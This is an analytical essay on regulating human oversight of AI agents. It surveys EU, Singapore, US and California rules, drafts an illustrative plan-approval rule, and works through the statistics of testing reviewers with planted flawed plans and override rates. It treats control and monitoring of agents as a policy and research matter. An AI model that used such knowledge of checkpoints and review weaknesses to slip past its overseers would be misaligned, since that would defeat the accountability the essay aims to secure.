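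The European Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". It plans separate guidelines on what the high-risk requirements mean in practice, which could clarify what Article 14 requires for agents. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, also has a guideline on Article 14. European standards bodies have been drafting a technical standard that covers human oversight, logging and transparency. Following it is voluntary, but once the EU recognises the standard, a provider that complies is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

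### Data protection law and the SCHUFA ruling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has been binding since 2018, and it covers agents as well as older software whenever they process personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A standard example is the automatic refusal of an online loan application.

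An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. This review happens after the decision, and only if the applicant asks for it. An applicant who doesn't suspect that the agent used the wrong payslips is unlikely to ask.

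Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities set out how much a person must do before a decision no longer counts as "solely" automated. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A token gesture is not enough, so an officer who approves every refusal without opening the file would not meet this standard.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice considered a related problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had given a lender a score for a woman, and the lender then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise, neither company would have been fully answerable, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated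 the score and SCHUFA had not refused the loan.

The ruling concerned a prediction, but its reasoning could extend to agents. Suppose one company's agent gathers an applicant's documents and recommends a refusal, and a bank officer follows the agent's recommendations almost every time. A court might find that the agent's recommendation was the real decision, even though the officer gave the final sign-off. The officer's override rate could then be used as evidence. It is a poor measure of how many errors the officer catches, but a rate near zero would make it harder for the bank to argue that the officer made the decisions. The bank could reply that the agent was right, but it would need records of actual reviews to show this.

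Article 22 protects individuals, so it would not cover the furniture maker's payment to Harlow Timber. It also concerns decisions rather than the steps that lead to them. If an agent opened another customer's file while reaching a correct loan decision, other parts of the GDPR would apply, but Article 22 would not. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to clarify when organisations may automate such decisions.

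The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, published a paper on human oversight of automated decisions in September 2025. The paper creates no new duties, but it examines common assumptions about what reviewers can achieve and warns against treating their mere presence as a safeguard.

### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's guidance on agents is much more specific, but it is advisory. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) launched the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework is for organisations that build their own agents and those that use other companies' products (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies.

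Unlike Article 14, the framework acknowledges that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows becomes "impractical at scale". It therefore advises organisations to choose significant checkpoints and support them with automated monitoring. To improve the quality of each review, it also advises that approval requests be short and clear, and that they state the risk or give a confidence score instead of presenting a long log.

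The evidence only partly supports this advice. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the shortest display led to the most unsafe approvals. Brevity helps only if the request still contains the fact that would make someone refuse. Tencent's CodeBuddy adds a plain-language explanation to complicated commands, including any side effects, which makes the request longer but easier to judge.

The framework also covers agents' plans. IMDA thinks a simple yes or no from a person is enough for straightforward actions such as opening a database, but that in more complex cases it may be more productive for the person to edit the agent's plan before it runs. It also suggests prompting the agent to check its plan against the user's instructions, and to summarise its understanding and ask for clarification before it starts. IMDA itself considers such instructions to a model weaker than limits built into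 the software. The framework does not specify what a plan should contain or recommend using software to make the agent follow it.

Organisations can check whether reviewers are paying attention by tracking how often they reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. IMDA warns that a low override rate may indicate rubber-stamping, and that short response times may indicate automation bias or fatigue. Response times are more useful for detecting missing reviews than for confirming good ones. An officer who accepts a 200-word plan after five seconds cannot have read it, but an officer who takes two minutes might have spent that time reading carefully or answering an email.

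The framework also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from the norm. This would find one careless officer in a careful team, but if nine of ten officers approve everything without reading the requests, it would flag the one who reads them.

The IMDA framework also recommends that reviewers learn how agents typically fail and have enough expertise to judge the work. IMDA gives the example of someone who uses an agent to write software but cannot tell whether the code is robust. X0PA, a recruitment company described in the framework, keeps human checkpoints at shortlisting and final selection. It trains recruiters to expect errors about unusual careers and candidates with little recorded history. IMDA also advises organisations to test before launch whether the agent asks for approval when it is supposed to.

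In May 2026, member of parliament Sylvia Lim asked what would lead the government to turn the voluntary framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) replied in writing that the framework sets out guidance and that organisations should not let high-stakes or irreversible actions go ahead without human review. The ministry named no trigger for binding rules, but said that it and sector regulators would continue to monitor how companies use agents and adjust the framework as necessary.

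The ministry's answer is stricter than parts of the framework. The framework lists payments as an example of an irreversible action, yet one of its levels of oversight lets an agent make payments below a set amount without asking. The two positions are compatible if a limit that a person sets in advance counts as human review, but the ministry's answer leaves open whether it does. Terminal 3's human resources director, for example, sets a ceiling before each payroll run, but the framework does not describe anyone reviewing the payments themselves.

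Financial firms in Singapore may face closer supervision. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank and financial regulator, consulted on AI risk guidelines for all financial institutions, covering generative AI and agents. Breaching its guidelines is not an offence, but it can affect how the authority assesses a firm's risk. A bank would therefore have more reason to follow them than to follow a voluntary framework.

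### US banking guidance that leaves agents out

On 17 April 2026, three US banking regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on the risks of using models. The new text is the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance does cover other AI and traditional statistical models. It therefore applies to a bank's default estimates, but not to a chatbot that writes letters to borrowers or an agent that pays out loans. If the agent uses a default estimate, the guidance covers only the estimate.

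For the models it covers, the guidance describes oversight of the model itself rather than review of individual decisions. Experts with enough independence and influence to get a model changed should challenge its design and results. The regulators call this "effective challenge". Banks should also compare a model's outputs with what happened later. This suits default estimates because the bank eventually learns who repaid, but an agent's run has no single later result that would show whether each step was acceptable.

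Under the same footnote, banks should still let their own risk management and governance practices guide the controls for agents and anything else the guidance omits. The guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers. Regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they can act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of law or to unsafe or unsound practices.

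*Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin in which the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued the guidance, said the regulators planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". On 9 July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consultancy CRA, still described this request as planned.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It focuses on the security and identity of agents and on how they connect with other systems. Better ways to identify agents could help a bank establish which agent made a payment and on whose authority. But the initiative develops voluntary standards and does not require anyone to approve an agent's actions.

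### California's definition of human involvement

California defines a human reviewer more exactly than the EU does. Its privacy agency's regulations on automated decision-making cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and healthcare. Businesses that use such technology must meet the new duties by 1 January 2027, which include telling people about the technology beforehand and, with some exceptions, letting them opt out.

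The technology falls outside these duties if a person is sufficiently involved in the decision. That person must:

- know how to interpret and use the technology's output
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision

An employer's agent for screening job applicants would be covered if it sent rejections by itself, but not if a recruiter who met all three conditions made each decision. In the EU, by contrast, a high-risk system is still high-risk after a reviewer is added, and the reviewer only helps it comply with the rules for high-risk systems.

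California's approach gives businesses a reason to add a reviewer, and the definition is meant to prevent them from adding one in name only. But the definition sets no minimum time. A recruiter who decides on 500 applicants in an eight-hour day has just under a minute for each. The employer would need records to determine whether someone can analyse a recommendation and other relevant information that quickly.

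The definition also covers only the final decision, not how the agent reached it. A recruiter could meet all three conditions without seeing the plan the agent used to choose where to search or which applications to leave out.

### Whether any of these rules requires plan approval

| Text | Whom it addresses | What a person should be able to do | Are agents covered? | Approval of an agent's plan | Status |
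|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | Understand, monitor, override and stop the system | If high-risk | Not mentioned | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Oversee with competence, training, authority and support | If high-risk | Not mentioned | Same dates |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that decide about individuals | Reconsider a decision when the person affected asks | Yes, for significant decisions | Not mentioned | Binding since 2018 |
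| Singapore's framework | Organisations that deploy agents | Approve at checkpoints and understand how agents fail | Yes | Suggests editing plans in complex cases | Voluntary |
| SR 26-2 | Mainly large US banks | Challenge a model and get it changed | No | Not mentioned | Issued April 2026, not enforceable |
| California's regulations | Businesses covered by the state's privacy law | Interpret the output, analyse it and change the decision | Yes, if they replace human decisions | Not mentioned | Compliance due by January 2027 |

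None of the binding rules in the table requires a person to approve a plan before the agent acts on it. Laws in other countries or rules for particular industries might.

The AI Act could still create such a duty indirectly. Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions, so if those instructions required a bank to review each plan, the bank would have to do so once the rules apply. This leaves much of the choice of oversight to the provider. A provider that wants its agent to seem fast has a commercial reason to choose lighter oversight, while one worried about liability might require approvals that the bank lacks the staff to carry out properly.

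## How a rule on plan review could be written and checked

A regulator could make plan approval compulsory instead of leaving the choice to providers and deployers. It would have to define which plans need approval and what they must contain, and it would need a way to tell whether someone reviewed a plan or only clicked to approve it. Published proposals cover some of these requirements.

### Published proposals

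Singapore's voluntary framework suggests that people edit plans in complex cases. On 3 July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a scheme for AI agents in finance. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* describes SAFR as covering how firms authorise an agent's actions, when human oversight begins and what firms record at each decision. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) states that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation.

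*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for AI in software security, proposes that an AI system should need a person's approval for an action that could do serious harm or is hard to undo, if there is enough time for an informed review. For urgent actions that the organisation can reverse, an accountable person sets limits in advance. If an action falls outside those limits and cannot wait for approval, the system may not take it.

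In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, an Apollo Research report, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) focus on checking the reviewers. They want AI companies to list the decisions in their own research that only people may authorise, such as deploying a model, and to report how often those people override deliberately flawed proposals. Companies would have to report this rate, but there would be no minimum score, and the rule would apply to only a few companies.

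### An illustrative rule

The following rule is an illustration rather than a published proposal, though several clauses borrow from published work.

| Clause | Wording |
|---|---|
| 1. Trigger | An agent needs an approved plan for any action that the deployer cannot reverse within one working day, if the action pays out more than 1,000, discloses confidential data, or significantly affects someone's rights, health or livelihood. Payments within one task count together. |
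| 2. Contents | The plan must state its purpose, the people and records it affects, the tools, any data the agent will disclose and to whom, the exact terms of each irreversible step, the maximum total, and when the agent must stop. |
| 3. Approver | A named person must approve the plan. That person must be able to do the task unaided, have the time and authority to refuse, have information beyond what the agent gathered, and gain nothing from approving. |
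| 4. Departures | Software must block any covered action outside the approved terms until an approver accepts a new version. Approval lapses after one working day. |
| 5. Records | The deployer must keep every version of the plan, what the approver saw, the decision and the reason for it, and a separate record of what the agent did. Nobody may be able to alter these records unnoticed. |
| 6. No answer | If no approver answers, the agent must not take the action. It may finish recording actions it has already taken. |

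For the furniture maker, clause 1 would cover paying suppliers but not reading delivery records or marking invoices as paid. Because payments count together, the agent could not avoid review by splitting Harlow Timber's 9,600 into ten payments of 960.

Deployers would be tempted to call too many actions reversible. The furniture maker, for example, could argue that it can always ask Harlow to return the money. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* lets an agent disconnect a live computer without approval only if the organisation has tested automatic restoration. A regulator could likewise accept an action as reversible only after the deployer has reversed one like it in a test. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), which sorts actions by reversibility and impact, warns that coarse categories block safe actions while fine ones become a burden to maintain. A fixed sum is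 crude, but the officer and the inspector can apply it the same way.

Clause 2 requires exact terms because, as Zhu and Cai point out, someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a single tool call. The plan also has to show what it would disclose, since this can differ between two plans for the same task. For example, the invoice agent might read delivery records itself or send them to an outside service, which would reveal the suppliers' prices to that service. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) recommends comparing plans by what they disclose and asking for separate approval of any extra access.

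Clause 3's requirement for outside information comes from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Its older guidance, *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*, says that reviewers who can use only the system's own data may not be reviewing meaningfully. The finance officer rejected the paint invoice because of a dispute that did not appear in the delivery record.

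Clause 4 requires an enforced plan. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a laboratory agent that already works this way. A scientist approves the samples the agent may use, its objective, the number of injections and the method before anything reaches the instrument. Software then checks each submission against the approved terms without asking the scientist again. Enforcing a plan is easier for an agent that controls a laboratory instrument, which accepts a narrow range of commands, than for one that browses the web.

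The same clause makes approvals lapse because facts change. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) warns that evidence can expire and that an approval may cover an earlier version of an action than the one the software carries out. The ban on departures from the plan would have stopped the fraudulent Harlow email, but a one-day limit would not have, because the email arrived during the run.

The separate record in clause 5 follows *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture that keeps numbered versions of each plan and logs execution separately, so an inspector can compare the two. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that reviewers should give reasons when they agree as well as when they disagree. If only disagreement required reasons, approving a plan would always take less work than refusing it.

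Clause 6 applies IMDA's recommended default of refusal. It would not stop a bank's agent from freezing a hijacked account at night, because clause 1 does not apply when the bank can unfreeze the account in the morning.

### Dividing the duties between provider and deployer

The furniture maker cannot rewrite the agent's software, and the provider does not know which invoices are in dispute. A workable rule would give each of them the part it controls:

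| Task | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the agent | Build a pause and a check that the agent cannot bypass | Switch them on and set the permitted sums and recipients |
| Showing the plan | Display exact terms and highlight changes | Give approvers other records to compare with the plan |
| Reviewing | State what expertise a review needs and how long it takes | Appoint, train and protect enough approvers |
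| Testing | Let deployers insert flawed plans that can never take effect | Run the tests and report the results |
| Updating | Announce new models and tools beforehand | Repeat the tests before relying on them |

Gardhouse and colleagues warn that agents widen the gaps in knowledge between the companies that build models, those that build systems and those that use them. They also argue that requiring providers to disclose information does not fix fragmented responsibility. An inspector should therefore ask each party for a demonstration. The provider would show that the software blocks a payment to an unapproved account, and the deployer would show that its officer notices a wrong account in a plan.

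IMDA advises organisations to settle these duties in their contracts with suppliers, and to reconsider the deployment if gaps remain. A large bank can negotiate such terms, but a furniture maker usually has to accept the provider's standard contract, so the rule would have to set out the provider's duties.

### Three kinds of duty

A regulator can require that a reviewer exists, that the reviewer follows a procedure, or that the review demonstrably catches errors.

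| Duty | What an inspector can verify | How a deployer could comply on paper only |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | A named reviewer with a working "refuse" button | The reviewer approves everything |
| Procedure | Plans, reasons, review times, caseloads and logs | The reviewer leaves each plan open for two minutes and pastes in the same reason |
| Performance | The share of planted flaws that reviewers stop, and of sound plans that they refuse | The deployer plants obvious flaws, warns the reviewers or tests only the best ones |

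Recruitment in the UK shows how a rule that only requires a human to be present fails. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring manager who considers a successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low automated score, so a human is present for both decisions. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and found that many who automate recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that employers did not realise they were doing so. If an inspector had asked these employers whether they had a human in the loop, they might have said yes and believed it, even though it was wrong.

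Duties to follow a procedure give an inspector more to examine. In *Human review*, part of its guidance on auditing AI, the ICO expects organisations to log overrides and the reasons for them, give reviewers manageable caseloads and check outsourced reviews. These records can expose rushed reviews and help establish who was responsible after a loss. Pan argues in The Business Times that a checkpoint may be worth keeping for audit or accountability even if people rarely intervene, provided the bank using it can explain what risk the checkpoint controls.

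A second person could also re-examine a sample of approved plans, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends. As with the chatbot's letters, though, a small sample can easily miss rare flaws.

Performance duties come closest to what a regulator wants to know, and they let deployers choose how to meet them. Zhu and Cai want evaluations of oversight to measure whether people detect problems, how well they intervene, how long it takes and whether the system recovers. Choosing a pass mark is difficult. Research on oversight relies heavily on artificial tasks and indirect measures, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review what AI companies' automated monitors flag, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for such reviewers as future work. A regulator could start by requiring deployers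 to run tests and report the results, then set a pass mark once it knows what trained reviewers can achieve.

### What a 3 percent override rate can mean

Override rates are cheap to collect, so a regulator might be tempted to use them in place of tests. The rate depends on three things that it does not reveal. If *e* is the share of plans that are flawed, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of sound plans that the reviewer refuses, then:

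override rate = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*

Two very different reviewers can therefore produce the same figure. These numbers are invented:

| Per 1,000 plans | Careful reviewer, good agent | Careless reviewer, poor agent |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed plans | 10 | 200 |
| Flawed plans refused | 9 | 20 |
| Sound plans refused | 21 | 10 |
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Flawed plans approved | 1 | 180 |

The override rate is more useful if the inspector also knows how often the agent's plans are flawed, because the catch rate cannot be higher than the override rate divided by the share of flawed plans. For the careless reviewer, that limit is 3 ÷ 20, or 15 percent, which is low enough to fail the deployer without further testing. The calculation sets no limit for the careful reviewer, whose override rate is higher than the share of flawed plans.

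*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes this comparison, and adds that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero "is not reviewing". That claim is too strong when the operator has reviewed only a few plans. If one plan in 1,000 is flawed, a reviewer who has seen 50 plans has probably never seen a flawed one. Someone also has to measure the agent's error rate independently, by checking a sample of plans much more thoroughly than the officer does.

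### Testing reviewers with planted plans

A planted plan gives the inspector a case with a known answer. Pistillo and colleagues point to two US precedents. The Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray images, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratories do not. The ICO lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an optional check on reviewers.

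Suppose an officer stops every flaw in 60 independent tests. If the officer's true miss rate is *m*, the chance of this result is (1 − *m*)⁶⁰. At a miss rate of 5 percent, the chance is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6 percent, and it is even lower at higher miss rates. The inspector can therefore conclude with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below about 5 percent. A shortcut for estimating this upper limit is to divide three by the number of clean tests, which here also gives 5 percent.

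A rule that demanded 60 clean tests would fail many good reviewers. Someone who misses only one flaw in 100 would still have a 45 percent chance of at least one miss. Longer tests that allow a miss or two are fairer and just as strict:

| Planted plans | Misses allowed | Chance of passing with a 1% miss rate | Chance of passing with a 5% miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 55% | 5% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% | 5% |
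| 124 | 2 | 87% | 5% |

The deployer must fix the number of tests beforehand. Otherwise it could keep testing until the results happened to look good.

The tests also have to be independent, because sixty versions of a changed bank account mostly measure whether the officer checks bank details. If six officers take ten tests each without a miss, the result describes the team's average. For each officer, ten tests without a miss rule out only miss rates above about 26 percent. The inspector must also count how often officers reject sound plans.

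A regulator must also decide whether to test the officer alone or the whole system. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the share of planted flaws that get past both the automated monitors and the people. This combined rate is what matters for preventing harm, but it can be low even when the reviewer catches nothing. For example, 5 percent of flaws get through if the software misses 10 percent and the officer catches half of those, but also if the software misses 5 percent and the officer approves everything. Deployers should therefore report both the combined rate and the officer's own miss rate.

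The whole system also needs measuring because an agent's own accuracy is a poor guide to how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which two systems working alone differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 percent reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 percent of its work, while the other needed them to review 29.6 percent.

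### What planted plans cannot show

Testers can plant only the kinds of flaws they have thought of. Suppose 95 of every 100 flawed plans have flaws of these kinds, and the officer misses 3 percent of those plans. The other five have flaws the testers did not anticipate, and the officer misses four. The tests would show a miss rate of 3 percent, while the true rate is nearly 7 percent. Running ten times as many tests would only make the 3 percent estimate more precise.

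If the new kind of failure is also the most harmful, even the true miss rate understates the problem. Airport screening has the same weakness, but screeners are always looking for a physical object, whereas a flaw in a plan might be a missing invoice or a sensible step taken for the wrong customer.

Reviewers may also perform better when they suspect a test, so Pistillo and colleagues think such tests probably overstate how much people catch in ordinary work. A failed test is therefore stronger evidence than a passed one. A failure shows that the officer misses problems someone had foreseen.

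It is also unclear who would run the tests. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that governments struggle to fund the technical expertise needed to regulate agents. If deployers test themselves, they choose how hard the tests are. Outside assessors could help, but only if they have access. Pistillo and colleagues report that most of the decisive evidence was redacted in the most extensive independent assessment so far of AI companies' internal use of agents.

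### Objections to a mandate

People who distrust human review expect a mandate to produce paperwork and someone to blame. Clause 5 would create a signed record of every bad plan an officer approves, which could put that officer in Elish's moral crumple zone. But the record would also show what the screen displayed and how many plans the deployer sent that day. The rule could state that an approval does not reduce the deployer's liability if the officer lacked time or information, or if the deployer ignored poor test results. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also recommends that overriding a system should not hurt anyone's career, which would rule out approval targets. These protections would reduce unfair blame, though they would add to the paperwork.

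Supporters of preset limits worry instead that a mandate would lock deployers into one design. Under clause 1, the research leader Baum and colleagues imagine might have to approve a plan for each message that discloses something confidential, even though she had already set limits for her agent. The rule could let a deployer replace plan approval with any control that stops at least as many planted flaws and refuses no more sound actions. An automated check might meet that standard for changed bank details, but it would probably fail a test that depended on knowing about damaged paint.

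Others doubt that a new rule is needed. Cihon's *Chilling autonomy* argues that existing laws on AI, liability, consumer protection and cybercrime already give policymakers tools to steer developers towards agents that people can oversee. Liability has the advantage of not prescribing a method, but it usually applies after someone has suffered a loss, and that person must be able to show what went wrong. A narrower rule requiring only the records in clause 5 would make existing liability law easier to use.

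Small deployers would carry the heaviest burden for their size. Mitchell and colleagues consider thorough testing of multi-step agents too expensive for most organisations. Testing reviewers is cheaper, but it is slow when there are few plans to review. If one plan in 50 is a planted test, a bank officer who reviews 50 plans a day completes 60 tests in 60 working days. An officer at the furniture maker who reviews five plans a week would need about 12 years to complete as many.

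Exempting reversible actions would remove much of this burden. The furniture maker could let its agent prepare payments without approval and have the software hold them until the officer releases them. Providers could also test the screen with volunteers from many small customers. The results would show whether the screen helps people notice flaws, but not whether the furniture maker's own officer reads it.

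The last objection comes from people who think some agents should not be in use at all. They fear that a mandate would work like the oversight policies Green criticises, and make a dangerous agent look acceptable because someone signs its plans. A seventh clause could answer them:

| Clause | Wording |
|---|---|
| 7. Prohibition | An agent must not take a covered action unless the deployer can show that a person or another control stops flawed actions of that kind before they take effect. |

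This clause would put the burden of proof on the deployer, as Green proposes. It would ban an agent that makes irreversible decisions about patients faster than a doctor can follow, unless the hospital had another tested safeguard. It would also ban slower agents whose plans nobody can judge, no matter how many people sign off on them.

The proof required would have to depend on how severe the harm could be. A miss rate below 5 percent might be good enough for supplier payments, but that limit might be far too high for an action that could kill someone. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 percent, reviewers would have to catch all of 299 planted plans. The tests would still cover only foreseen failures, so where the potential harm is most severe, a regulator might reasonably refuse permission even if a deployer's reviewers had passed every test.
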